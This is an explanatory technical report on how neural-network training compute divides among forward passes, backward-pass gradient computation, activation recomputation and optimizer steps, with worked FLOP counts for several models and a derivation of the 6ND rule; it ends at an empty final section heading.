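# How Training Compute Divides Between Gradient Computation and Other Work

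## What training compute counts, and what "gradient computation" can mean

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Nearly all large models today are neural networks, which learn by gradient descent. The computer measures how wrong the network's output is, works out how much each adjustable number in the network contributed to the error, and shifts those numbers slightly to reduce the error. The gradient is the result of the second step.

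Interest in these counts is fairly recent. In 2018, OpenAI argued in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* that compute is easy to quantify, whereas better algorithms and better data are hard to track, and that the compute used to train a single model was the figure most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. That figure includes both operations that compute gradients and operations that do other work, and the split depends on what one includes in each category.

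### One training step

In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection published enough numbers about its language model Beam to follow a single training step.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Beam's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens. The model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, mostly in large matrices that multiply whatever passes through the network. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, but most of its layers hold 256 separate blocks of them, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of the experts in such a layer. Each token therefore uses only 23.4 billion parameters. Operation counts depend on this smaller number, written N.

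Each step of training uses one batch of text. Reflection's figures imply batches of about 50.3 million tokens, or 3,072 sequences of 16,384 tokens. The step begins with the forward pass, which runs the model on the batch. The model turns each token into a list of 5,120 numbers, passes that list through 52 layers of matrix multiplications and other, less compute-intensive operations, and then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It does this at every position of every sequence, so one forward pass produces about 50 million predictions.

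The right answer for each prediction is the next token in the text. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.01 gives 4.6, and 1 gives zero. Averaging the losses over the batch gives a single number.

The backward pass computes the gradient of the loss. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The computer starts from the loss, works backward through the layers, and does two calculations at each layer. One gives the activation gradient, which carries the error to the layer below, and the other gives the weight gradient, which shows how the layer's parameters should change.

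The optimizer step then turns the finished gradient into new parameter values. In its simplest form the rule is

w ← w − ηg,

where w is a parameter, g its entry in the gradient and η a small number called the learning rate. With η at 0.001 and g at 0.2, the parameter falls by 0.0002. Adam, the optimizer from whose family Reflection picked its own, also keeps running averages of past gradients. The research organisation Epoch AI puts Adam's cost at about 18 FLOP per parameter, which sounds like a lot next to the other costs until one notices that the computer pays it once per batch and the others once per token. For Beam it comes to roughly a millionth of the step, even with all 501.3 billion parameters included.

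Then the next batch comes in. Beam's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took about 473,000 such steps and 23.8 trillion tokens. D stands for the number of tokens processed.

The forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token and the backward pass about 4N, because the backward pass computes two gradients at each layer. One step of Beam's pre-training therefore took about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for the forward pass and 4.7 × 10¹⁸ for the backward pass.

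### A count and a rate

FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed and is the figure chip makers advertise. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many authors write "FLOPs" for the first and "FLOPS" for the second. The guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* blames this notation for errors of a factor of ten in comparisons between papers. Reflection used GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) with a peak speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s each. At that speed, one chip would need about 52 minutes for one of Beam's batches and all 6,144 together would need half a second, but in practice a step took about three seconds.

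Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. Some authors count this pair of steps as one operation, but chip makers and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* count it as two, so figures compared without checking the convention can be off by a factor of two. Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which is an amount of computation, not a rate. It equals the work done in a day by a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

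### Two ways to estimate a total

The first way is to count operations. If each token takes 2N operations forward and 4N backward, a run over D tokens takes about 6ND. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, wrote this as C ≈ 6NBS, where B is the batch size in tokens and S is the number of steps, so BS = D. For Beam's pre-training, 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula leaves out some small items, such as part of the attention mechanism, which Reflection puts at about 2% of the total.

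The second way multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed they achieve on useful work. Beam's pre-training occupied 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days. Average utilisation was 18% while steps were running, and 77% of the time went to steps that were kept in the final model. The rest was lost to crashes, restarts and other uses of the cluster. Multiplying these figures by the GPUs' peak speed gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

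The two results for Beam lie within a tenth of each other, but Reflection calculated its utilisation from the 6N rule, so the agreement mainly shows that the calculations are consistent. OpenAI's comparison for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is a better test. Counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and GPU time with an assumed utilisation of 33% gave 0.0058. The two methods agree less closely for EngGPT2, an Italian language model. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, added up GPU-hours stage by stage and arrived at 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, while the 6ND rule, applied to the model's 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, gives 4.5 × 10²², about a fifth less. Epoch AI prefers counting, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of its database of AI models, because the hardware method usually involves a guess at utilisation. Even the entries that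 the database marks "confident" have an error band of a factor of three either way.

### Numerators and denominators

The share of compute that goes to gradients is a fraction, and people fill in both halves of it differently.

The narrowest definition of "gradient computation" counts only the weight gradients. They are the only part of the backward pass that the optimizer uses, so one can argue that everything else is overhead. An appendix to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a paper on how fine-tuning changes a model, splits the 6ND total into 2ND for the forward pass, 2ND for activation gradients and 2ND for weight gradients. Weight gradients are therefore a third of the compute in a training step.

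In this report, "gradient computation" means the whole backward pass unless stated otherwise, which is how most people use the term. The backward pass makes up two thirds of the compute in an ordinary training step. Counting only the weight gradients would leave out work they depend on, because no layer below the top can get its weight gradients until the activation gradients have reached it. The "backward share" of a compute total is the fraction that goes to backward passes.

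A wider reading of "gradient computation" counts all work on the examples the model learns from, including the forward pass and optimizer step. This reading can also be defended, because the backward pass needs the loss and intermediate results from the forward pass. In ordinary pre-training, the model learns from practically all the text it processes, so nearly the whole step counts on this reading.

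The denominator can be a single step, as in those three figures, or the final training run, meaning everything that produced the released model. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, asks for compute in the second sense, "across all model stages". One of those stages is now usually reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs called rollouts, receives a score for each and learns from the scores. Generating a rollout takes forward passes but no backward ones. Reflection ran this stage of Beam's training for about four weeks on some 10,500 GPUs, using more than twice the GPU-days of pre-training, and assigned roughly four to five chips to generation for each one that did training. Beam's backward share over the whole run was therefore below two thirds.

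The backward pass's share of compute depends on what is counted. For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token (2N), another by a fixed reference model (2N), and the usual 6N for the learning itself. The total is 10N per token, of which the backward pass accounts for 4N, or 40%.

The broadest denominator is all of a developer's research compute, including experiments, failed runs and data generation. *It's All Training* (2026) reports this breakdown for a small project that trained models on synthetic text. Of the project's 16,044 GPU-hours, 10,804 went to generating text and 5,131 to training and fine-tuning. If the training hours divide between forward and backward passes in the same proportion as the FLOP, backward passes took 21% of the project's GPU-hours. Their share of its FLOP may well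 have been higher, because chips tend to run far below their peak speed when they generate text one token at a time.

The table compares the numerators with the denominators. The final-run figures are for a hypothetical model with half of its FLOP in pre-training and half in reinforcement learning, under the 10N accounting. The last column covers the synthetic-text project and is in GPU-hours.

| What counts as gradient computation | One pre-training step | Final run, half pre-training and half reinforcement learning | All of one project's computing |
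|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gradients only | 33% | 27% | 11% |
| Whole backward pass | 67% | 53% | 21% |
| All work in training steps (forward, backward, optimizer) | nearly 100% | 80% | 32% |

Gradient computation can therefore account for anywhere from about a tenth to nearly all of training compute, depending on how both terms are defined.

Published totals differ in the same way, even though they use the same unit. Epoch AI's database gives a figure for each model's pre-training, including that of any older model it builds on, and lists fine-tuning in a separate column. *Piccolo* (2026), a paper on models that make decisions, gives a total of 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which covers 647 training attempts and assumes the chips always ran at peak speed. This total is an upper limit on what the chips could have done in that time, and has little in common with a 6ND count for one finished model.

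Forecasters nevertheless extrapolate such totals, as Epoch AI did when it found that the training compute of leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Regulators compare them with legal thresholds, and some researchers compare them with estimates of the computation in a human brain. All three uses depend on FLOPs being comparable from one total to another.

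## Why the backward pass costs about twice the forward pass

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so a single layer is enough to work out what the backward pass costs. A linear layer takes a list of numbers for each token and produces another list, in which every number is a weighted sum of the inputs. If X holds the inputs for a whole batch, one row per token, and W holds the weights, the layer computes

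Y = XW.

Suppose the batch has B tokens, and the layer takes in P numbers per token and outputs M. Each entry of Y needs P multiplications and about as many additions. Y has B × M entries, so the forward pass requires 2BPM FLOP. The layer has P × M weights, so the forward pass uses 2 FLOP per weight per token.

In the backward pass, the layer receives a matrix G from the layer above. G has the same shape as Y, and each of its entries gives the rate at which the loss changes with the matching entry of Y. The chain rule of calculus then gives the two gradients:

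weight gradient = XᵀG

activation gradient = GWᵀ

(The raised T means that rows and columns swap places.) The weight gradient has P × M entries, each a sum over the B tokens, and the activation gradient has B × P entries, each a sum over the M outputs. Each gradient therefore takes 2BPM FLOP, the same as the forward pass. All three multiplications combine the same three dimensions and differ only in which one they sum over, so they need the same number of FLOP whatever the layer's shape.

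The same count works for a single weight w that connects an input x to an output y. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies x by w and adds the product to y. In the backward pass, it multiplies the error at y by w and adds the product to the error at x. It also multiplies the error at y by x and adds the product to the gradient of w. The total is three multiplications and three additions per token, or 6 FLOP.

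For a model with N parameters, the forward pass takes 2N FLOP per token and the backward pass takes 4N, for a total of 6N. Training on D tokens therefore takes 6ND FLOP, which is known as the 6ND rule. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the rule this way.

### A small network, row by row

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla examined the ratio in a 2021 study that Epoch AI publishes. One of their test networks, OneNet, is small enough to follow in full. It takes one number, passes it through hidden layers of 4,096 and 128 units, and outputs 10 numbers. After each hidden layer, a ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has 529,664 weights.

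The table gives the FLOP for a batch of 64 examples. It leaves out biases, which are constants added to each layer's outputs, and counts a ReLU as one operation per number. The forward pass follows the rows from top to bottom, and the backward pass follows them in reverse.

| Part of the network | Forward pass | Weight gradient | Activation gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, 1 → 4,096 | 524,288 | 524,288 | none |
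| ReLU | 262,144 | none | 262,144 |
| Second layer, 4,096 → 128 | 67,108,864 | 67,108,864 | 67,108,864 |
| ReLU | 8,192 | none | 8,192 |
| Third layer, 128 → 10 | 163,840 | 163,840 | 163,840 |
| Loss | 640 | none | 640 |
| Total | 68,067,968 | 67,796,992 | 67,543,680 |

The two gradients together take 135.3 million FLOP against 68.1 million for the forward pass, a ratio of 1.99. Almost all of this compute is in the second layer, which has 99% of the weights. The ReLUs have a ratio of 1:1, but they do too little arithmetic to change the overall ratio much.

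The first layer also has a ratio of 1:1. It needs no activation gradient because its input is the data, which training doesn't change. The first layer is tiny in OneNet, but in LinearNet, another of the test networks, it has 616.6 million of the 617.1 million weights. LinearNet has the same hidden layers as OneNet, but its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. For a batch of 64 images, its forward pass takes 79.0 billion FLOP and its backward pass takes 79.1 billion.

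This exception does not apply to large language models. Their first layer is a table that assigns each token a list of numbers, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic, as Epoch AI notes in its guide to estimating compute. The table's entries are usually trained too, so the backward pass has to carry the error through every matrix multiplication to reach them, and each multiplication has the full 2:1 ratio.

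### The cheap gradient principle

The backward pass computes the whole gradient with about as much computation as two forward passes, and the result is exact up to rounding. A more obvious method is to change each parameter slightly in turn, rerun the forward pass and measure how much the loss changes, but this only approximates the gradient. It also takes n + 1 forward passes for n parameters, including one for the unchanged network. OneNet would need 529,665 passes for one gradient, and Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, would need more than 405 billion.

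The backward pass saves work by reusing intermediate results. A weight in OneNet's first layer can affect the loss only through the 128 units of the second layer. Once the computer has calculated how the loss depends on those 128 values, it can use the result for every weight in earlier layers instead of tracing each weight's effect all the way to the loss. This works because the loss is a single number. A network with a thousand separate losses, each needing its own gradient, would in general need a thousand backward passes.

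Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved a general version of this result. They were not thinking about machine learning. They wanted to show that certain functions are expensive to compute, and for that they needed to relate the cost of one function to the cost of many. Their theorem covers any function f of n variables that is built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division:

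L(f, ∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ) ≤ 3L(f).

L is the smallest number of multiplications and divisions needed, not counting additions or multiplications by constants. By this measure, computing a function together with all its derivatives takes at most 3 times as many operations as computing the function alone, regardless of the number of variables. If every operation is counted, the factor is 4.

Baur and Strassen also give a more detailed bound. If computing f takes A additions or subtractions and M multiplications or divisions, none of them by constants, then computing f and all its derivatives takes at most 2A + M additions or subtractions and 3M multiplications or divisions. In a matrix product, A and M are about equal, so the function takes about 2M operations, and the function with its derivatives takes at most about 6M. This is the same threefold increase as from 2N to 6N in the rule for neural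 networks.

People who work on automatic differentiation (software that computes derivatives of programs) call this the cheap gradient principle and often cite a 2008 textbook by Griewank and Walther for it. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the observation to Philip Wolfe in 1982. Yurii Nesterov worked on fast automatic differentiation in 1984, according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026).

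The constant depends on what one counts and on the kind of program. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a bound of 5 for arithmetic circuits, in which each operation is a node in a diagram. *DiffSharp* (2015), which describes a differentiation library, gives 3 as the usual upper limit. In its timings on a standard test function from chemistry, the ratio approached 2 as the number of variables grew. *Denotationally Correct, Purely Functional, Efficient Reverse-mode Automatic Differentiation* (2022) proves a bound of 4 × 3ᵖ for one small programming language, where p is how deeply a program nests a certain array operation. This bound can be large for deeply nested programs, but it does not grow with the number of parameters.

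The 1983 theorem does not strictly apply to most neural networks, because a ReLU has no derivative at zero. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) extends the principle to such functions, using a generalised gradient that matches what training software computes.

The backward pass still takes compute, and the chips must also store the forward pass's intermediate results or recalculate them. But without the principle, gradient descent on billions of parameters would be infeasible, and methods that train with forward passes alone must find a way to avoid running n + 1 of them.

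### Small batches, frozen layers and adapters

Hobbhahn and Sevilla put the range of possible backward-to-forward ratios at 1:1 to 3:1. The upper end comes from very small batches, and partly from counting the weight update as part of the backward pass. With plain gradient descent, the update takes 2 FLOP per parameter, once per batch. For OneNet, that is 1.06 million FLOP. In a batch of 64, the update moves the ratio from 1.99 to 2.00, but in a batch of one it takes as many FLOP as the whole forward pass and raises the ratio to 2.98. For LinearNet, a batch of one raises the ratio from 1:1 to 2:1. If the weight update is counted separately, the backward pass takes the same multiple of the forward pass at every batch size. A language model trained on millions of tokens per batch has a ratio near 2:1 whether or not the update is included.

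Convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, have a backward-to-forward ratio close to 2:1 even for a single image, provided they have enough layers. They use each weight many times per image, so updating the weights adds little to the total compute. The first layer of the study's convolutional test network applies its 4,704 weights at 12,544 positions in a 224-by-224 image, which takes 118 million FLOP, while updating those weights takes 9,408 FLOP. This reuse is also why the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter fails for such networks. Epoch AI suggests using 2 FLOP per connection instead, counting each use of a weight as a separate connection.

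Fine-tuning is another exception, because developers often freeze part of a model, leaving those parameters unchanged while they train the rest. A frozen parameter requires 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The computer can skip the frozen parameter's weight gradient, but it still needs the activation gradient to train parameters in earlier layers.

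The compute that frozen layers need therefore depends on their position. If nothing below them is being trained, the backward pass can stop before it reaches them, so they need compute only for the forward pass.

| Type of layer | Forward pass | Activation gradient | Weight gradient | Total per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with trained layers below | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Trained, with nothing trained below | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
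| Frozen, with trained layers below | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Frozen, with nothing trained below | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Training a deep model with half its parameters frozen takes an average of about 5 FLOP per parameter per token if the frozen half is at the top, and about 4 if it is at the bottom. A developer who reports only "half the model frozen" therefore hasn't given enough information for an accurate count.

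Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the whole model and trains small additions to it. Next to each large weight matrix it places two thin ones, whose product is added to the original. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, works out the cost for a matrix with n rows and n columns and thin matrices of width r, called the rank. Full fine-tuning takes 3n² multiply-adds per token, one n² for each of the three multiplications. LoRA needs the forward pass and activation gradient for the large matrix, which is 2n², and all three multiplications for both thin ones, which is 6nr. Relative to full fine-tuning, the cost is

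(2n² + 6nr) / 3n² = 2/3 + 2r/n.

With n = 4,096 and a rank of 32, this is 68%. At rank 512, the highest in the company's experiments, it is 92%. The saving disappears once the rank reaches a sixth of n. At low ranks, the forward and backward passes take nearly the same compute, so the backward pass's share falls from two thirds to about half. The calculation leaves out attention, which can be significant for long texts.

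Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learned as much per example as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than LoRA's small matrices could store, and in some settings when the batches were large. So LoRA can produce as good a model as full fine-tuning with a third less compute, because it doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights.

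### Measurements of the ratio

The ratio of backward to forward compute was less settled in the early 2020s than the algebra might suggest. Epoch AI's guide estimates training compute by multiplying the forward pass's compute by 3 in its main text but by 3.5 in an appendix on recurrent networks. The 3.5 multiplier implies a ratio of 2.5:1.

Hobbhahn tried to settle the question by measurement, using a profiler, a tool that records a running program's operations. The test covered 13 image classifiers, including AlexNet and several versions of the ResNet and VGG networks, on a single Tesla P100 GPU. Several tools could count the forward pass, and their counts agreed. Only NVIDIA's profiler could count the backward pass, and it made strange mistakes. The count per image should not depend on the batch size, but for some networks it changed between batches of 1, 64 and 128. The profiler also recorded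 some operations as zero FLOP and counted others more than once, including one in VGG13 that it counted 16 times.

After Hobbhahn removed the duplicates, convolutional and linear layers had a backward-to-forward ratio of 2:1, while ReLUs and pooling layers (which shrink an image by summarising neighbouring values) had a ratio of 1:1. Most whole networks were near 2:1. The clearest exceptions were MobileNet and EfficientNet, probably because the profiler miscounted a type of layer that both use. Hobbhahn could not restore the missing operations.

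In the follow-up with Sevilla, the researchers looked for exceptions to the 2:1 ratio. As the batch grew, OneNet's measured ratio fell from about 3:1 towards 2:1, and LinearNet's fell towards 1:1. The convolutional network's ratio did not visibly change. In another test, a convolutional network's ratio started well below 2:1 with no middle layers and approached 2:1 as the researchers added them, because the first layer made up a smaller share of the total.

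These results fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers decided which records were errors partly based on the count they expected, and added by hand some operations they believed the profiler had missed. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a mistake. The derivation is a better reason to believe the 2:1 ratio, and the profiler results mainly confirm that real software does the multiplications in the derivation.

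The backward pass can take less than twice as long as the forward pass, even though it uses about twice the FLOP. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, timed one layer of a language model with 22 billion parameters. The forward pass took 7.7 milliseconds and the backward pass 11.9, a ratio of 1.55:1. The backward pass therefore took 61% of the time, compared with about 67% of the FLOP. One likely reason is that the software exchanged data between chips while it calculated weight gradients, so the backward pass spent less time waiting for data. Splitting GPU-hours in the same proportion as FLOP is a reasonable approximation, but it can be off by several percentage points.

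### What 6ND leaves out

The 6ND rule counts multiplications by parameters, but the attention mechanism in language models also multiplies activations by each other. In each layer, attention compares a token's activations with those of other tokens in the text, then mixes in information from the tokens that match best. The number of comparisons per token grows with the length of the text, while N stays the same.

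Korthikanti and colleagues give a fuller formula for the forward and backward passes of one batch:

72BLsh² × (1 + s/6h + v/12hL).

B is now the number of texts in the batch, and s is their length in tokens. The model has L layers and a vocabulary of v entries, and it represents each token as a list of h numbers. The 1 in the brackets stands for the weights in the layers, 12h² per layer at 6 FLOP each per token. The term s/6h accounts for attention, and v/12hL accounts for the final layer, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The final layer is an ordinary matrix multiplication, so 6ND covers it as long as N includes its weights, but 6ND leaves out attention.

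How To Scale Your Model puts attention's compute at s/8h of the rest. The figure is lower because it assumes a newer design with more weights per layer. Attention then takes as much compute as everything else once the text is eight times as long as h, which is about 37,000 tokens for Gemma-27B, a Google model with h = 4,608. At 8,192 tokens, attention adds 22%. At 131,072 tokens, it takes 3.6 times as much compute as the rest, and 6ND would count less than a quarter of the total. These estimates are high for many models because both formulas assume that every token is compared with every other. In a language model, tokens attend only to earlier ones, and some designs limit most layers to nearby text.

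Attention does not change the 2:1 ratio. Both matrices in an attention product depend on the layers below, so both need a gradient, and each forward multiplication leads to two backward ones. Neither matrix is a set of weights, so all the backward work for these products goes to activation gradients. If these products make up half the FLOP in a training step, weight gradients take a sixth of the total instead of a third, while the backward share stays at two thirds.

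The omission has usually been small because developers do most of their training on fairly short texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the simple formula, 6ND, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count. Most of the training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% used texts of 131,000. If that 5% refers to tokens, it took almost as much attention arithmetic as the other 95%, because attention takes about 16 times as much arithmetic per token at the greater length. 6ND would soon become useless if a developer moved most of the training to long texts, and Erben and colleagues recommend more detailed formulas if typical lengths pass 100,000 tokens.

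Choosing N takes more care for mixture-of-experts models, such as Reflection's Beam. Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, and the ratio for those is the usual 2:1. Using the wrong N causes a much larger error than leaving out attention. Counting all of Beam's parameters would raise its pre-training total from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 7.2 × 10²⁵, about 21 times as much. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Beam's pre-training total is about a third of that threshold, but counting all the parameters would put it at about seven times the threshold.

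Erben and colleagues adjust the 6ND formula for BitNet, a type of language model that stores each weight in about one bit and so uses much less energy for arithmetic. They note that an addition and a multiplication together use 7.66 picojoules in a standard model and 0.20 in BitNet, a factor of about 38, and they divide the 6 by that factor to get 0.16ND. But BitNet still performs an operation for each connection, with less energy per operation. The formula's result is therefore closer to an energy estimate than to a count of operations, and it isn't directly comparable with an ordinary 6ND figure.

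## Recomputation, optimizer steps and idle hardware

The 6ND rule counts only the arithmetic that training needs in principle. In a real run, the chips also repeat part of that arithmetic to save memory, do a little more to update the parameters, and sit idle much of the time. The repeated arithmetic lowers the backward pass's share of the run's FLOP, while idle time makes the run longer and more expensive without changing its FLOP.

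### Activation recomputation

The weight gradient of a layer is XᵀG, so the backward pass can't calculate it without X, the layer's inputs from the forward pass. These inputs and the other intermediate results are called activations. During inference, the chip can discard most activations as soon as the next layer has used them. In training it has to keep them until the backward pass returns to the layer that needs them, so it keeps the first layer's activations longest. Morlier, Symons and colleagues (2026) note in *MONET* that some operations need very little of this stored data. A ReLU, for example, needs only the sign of each output, while a matrix multiplication needs its full inputs.

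Korthikanti and colleagues added up the activations for one layer of a standard language model. With 16-bit numbers, the layer has to store

Bsh(34 + 5as/h) bytes,

where B is the number of texts processed at once, s their length in tokens, h the width of the model and a the number of attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side. The second term comes from attention, where each head's comparisons between tokens produce s² numbers per text.

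GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, has 96 layers, 96 heads and a width of 12,288. For one text of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives 2.9 gigabytes of activations per layer, or 275 gigabytes for all the layers. An A100, the GPU in these experiments, has 80 gigabytes of memory, which must also hold parameters and the optimizer's running averages. Splitting every layer across eight GPUs reduces the activations to 34 gigabytes per GPU. Giving each group of GPUs its own block of layers doesn't reduce the peak further, because the first group has to start on new texts before the backward passes for earlier ones reach it. It therefore holds about as many activations as if it had all the layers.

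The usual remedy is to discard most activations and recompute them later. In full recomputation, the chips keep only the input to each layer, which takes 2Bsh bytes, or 50 megabytes per layer and 4.8 gigabytes in total for GPT-3. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the chips run the layer forward again from its stored input, use the regenerated activations to compute the gradients, and then discard them.

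Full activation recomputation adds one forward pass, or 2N FLOP per token. Model FLOP (the operations training mathematically requires) stay at 6ND, but hardware FLOP (all the operations the chips execute) rise to 8ND. The backward pass still takes 4ND, so its share of hardware FLOP falls from 67% to 50%.

With recomputation, timing the backward pass overstates the share of work that goes to gradients, because the repeated forward pass happens during the backward pass. In Korthikanti and colleagues' timings of a layer from a 22-billion-parameter model, recomputation lengthened the backward pass from 11.9 to 19.5 milliseconds, which raised its share of the time from 61% to 72%. Measuring the compute used for gradients therefore requires separating out the repeated work.

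Full recomputation adds a lot of computation, most of which is avoidable. Attention's activations take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to regenerate. For GPT-3, the attention term 5as/h equals 80 and the rest of the layer contributes 34, so attention accounts for 70% of the activation memory. Korthikanti and colleagues therefore proposed selective recomputation, which repeats only the attention products and a few operations around them that require little computation.

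"Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" gives the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP under selective recomputation as about 1 + s/6h, where s is the sequence length and h is the hidden size. With s = 2,048 and h = 12,288, s/6h is 2,048/73,728, or 0.028. Recomputation therefore raises total FLOP by about 3% and lowers the backward pass's share from 66.7% to 64.9%.

Even this seems to overstate the cost. By the paper's count, the forward attention products in a layer take 4Bs²h FLOP, and the layer's other multiplications take 72Bsh² over a whole training step. Dividing the first by the second gives s/18h, a third of the published term. Adding the backward work on the attention products gives s/6h, but selective recomputation repeats only the forward work. For GPT-3, the corrected overhead is about 0.9%. The correction hardly matters at GPT-3's sequence length, but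 it grows in proportion to s, so it would matter for long texts.

Selective recomputation increased the running time of the layer from the 22-billion-parameter model by 7%. In models with 530 billion and a trillion parameters, selective recomputation combined with a better way of dividing activations among chips added 2%, compared with 36% for full recomputation.

Developers can also choose activation by activation. Morlier and colleagues describe a standard way to set up the problem. Each activation a has a memory cost mₐ and a recomputation cost rₐ, and xₐ is 1 if the chips store it and 0 if they recompute it. The best plan minimises

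Σ rₐ(1 − xₐ), subject to Σ mₐxₐ ≤ M,

where M is the available memory. They point out a weakness in measuring rₐ in FLOP, which is that the FLOP of an operation can be a poor guide to its time. PyTorch, a widely used software library for training, has a compiler that recomputes some simple operations because this can be faster than fetching the stored results from memory. The run then executes more FLOP and finishes sooner.

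Neither the 6ND rule nor the EU's rules for calculating training compute count recomputation.

### Optimizer steps

Adam needs about 18 FLOP per parameter, compared with 2 for plain gradient descent. In Epoch AI's breakdown, updating the running averages of the gradient and its square takes about 7, correcting them for their starting values takes 6, and the update itself takes 5.

The optimizer step happens only once per batch, so its share of the arithmetic shrinks as batches grow. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, Adam takes 18N FLOP per batch, while the forward and backward passes take 6N FLOP per token. The ratio of Adam's arithmetic to that of the passes is therefore 3 divided by the number of tokens in the batch. This ratio is 3 for one token, 1% for 300 tokens and less than a millionth for 4 million tokens. At Adam's rate, all the optimizer steps in Beam's pre-training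 would together take about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a single training step.

Muon, a newer optimizer, requires more computation than Adam. It treats each weight matrix as a whole rather than treating each parameter separately, as Adam does. It first adds the new gradient to a decaying sum of earlier ones, known as the momentum. A momentum matrix usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and Muon replaces it with a matrix in which all directions have about equal strength. It then subtracts a small multiple of this matrix from the weights.

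Calculating that matrix exactly would be slow, so Muon uses an approximation, the Newton–Schulz method. Starting from the momentum matrix X, scaled down to a standard size, it repeats

X ← aX + bXXᵀX + c(XXᵀ)²X

five times, with a, b and c chosen to push the strength of every direction towards 1. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, an article on speeding up this method, gives the cost for a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is the smaller number. Five rounds take 20mn² + 10n³ FLOP.

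During training, the forward and backward passes use 6mn FLOP per token for an m × n matrix. For a square matrix, Muon's five orthogonalization rounds increase this compute by a fraction equal to 5n divided by the number of tokens in the batch. Muon users usually quote this overhead as the number of rounds times the model's width, divided by the batch size in tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it with batches of up to 16 million tokens. At the largest batch size, Muon would have added 5 × 16,384 / 16,000,000, or about 0.5%.

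In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert processes only some of the tokens, but the optimizer still has to process every expert's matrices. Beam has 256 experts in each of 49 layers, and each expert has three matrices of 5,120 by 2,560. Running Newton–Schulz on all of them would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per step, which is about 3,500 times as much as Adam but only 0.45% of the step's compute.

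Muon takes a larger share of time than of FLOP. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, the method accounts for 2% to 17% of training time, depending on batch size, cluster size and how the developer divides the work. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) measured a billion-parameter model on one GPU and found that the forward and backward passes took 91.2% of each step and Newton–Schulz took 8.8%. It also tested an add-on to Muon that needs far fewer FLOP than Newton–Schulz but took nearly as long, because nobody had optimised its code for the GPU.

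On a cluster, the chips also have to exchange data for the optimizer. Newton–Schulz needs a complete matrix, but large runs usually spread each matrix over many chips. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model with 80 billion parameters, describes assigning each matrix to one GPU, which collected the pieces of momentum, did the calculation and sent back the result. While the chips processed one group of matrices, they moved the data for the next. This roughly halved the time of an optimizer step.

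*Gram Newton-Schulz* proposes doing most of the calculation on the smaller n × n matrix XXᵀ. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, this cuts the FLOP by 68% compared with a typical implementation. The measured Newton–Schulz time fell by 40% to 50%.

Developers accept the extra computation because a model learns more from each step with Muon. The AliceAI report cites earlier work in which Muon matched AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with about half the training FLOP. Kimi K2 Thinking (2025), GLM-5 (2026) and DeepSeek-V4 (2026) all used Muon. Using an extra half a percent of training FLOP on the optimizer can apparently save far more on forward and backward passes, so a component with a small share of the FLOP can still have a large effect on how many a run needs.

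### Where the hardware time goes

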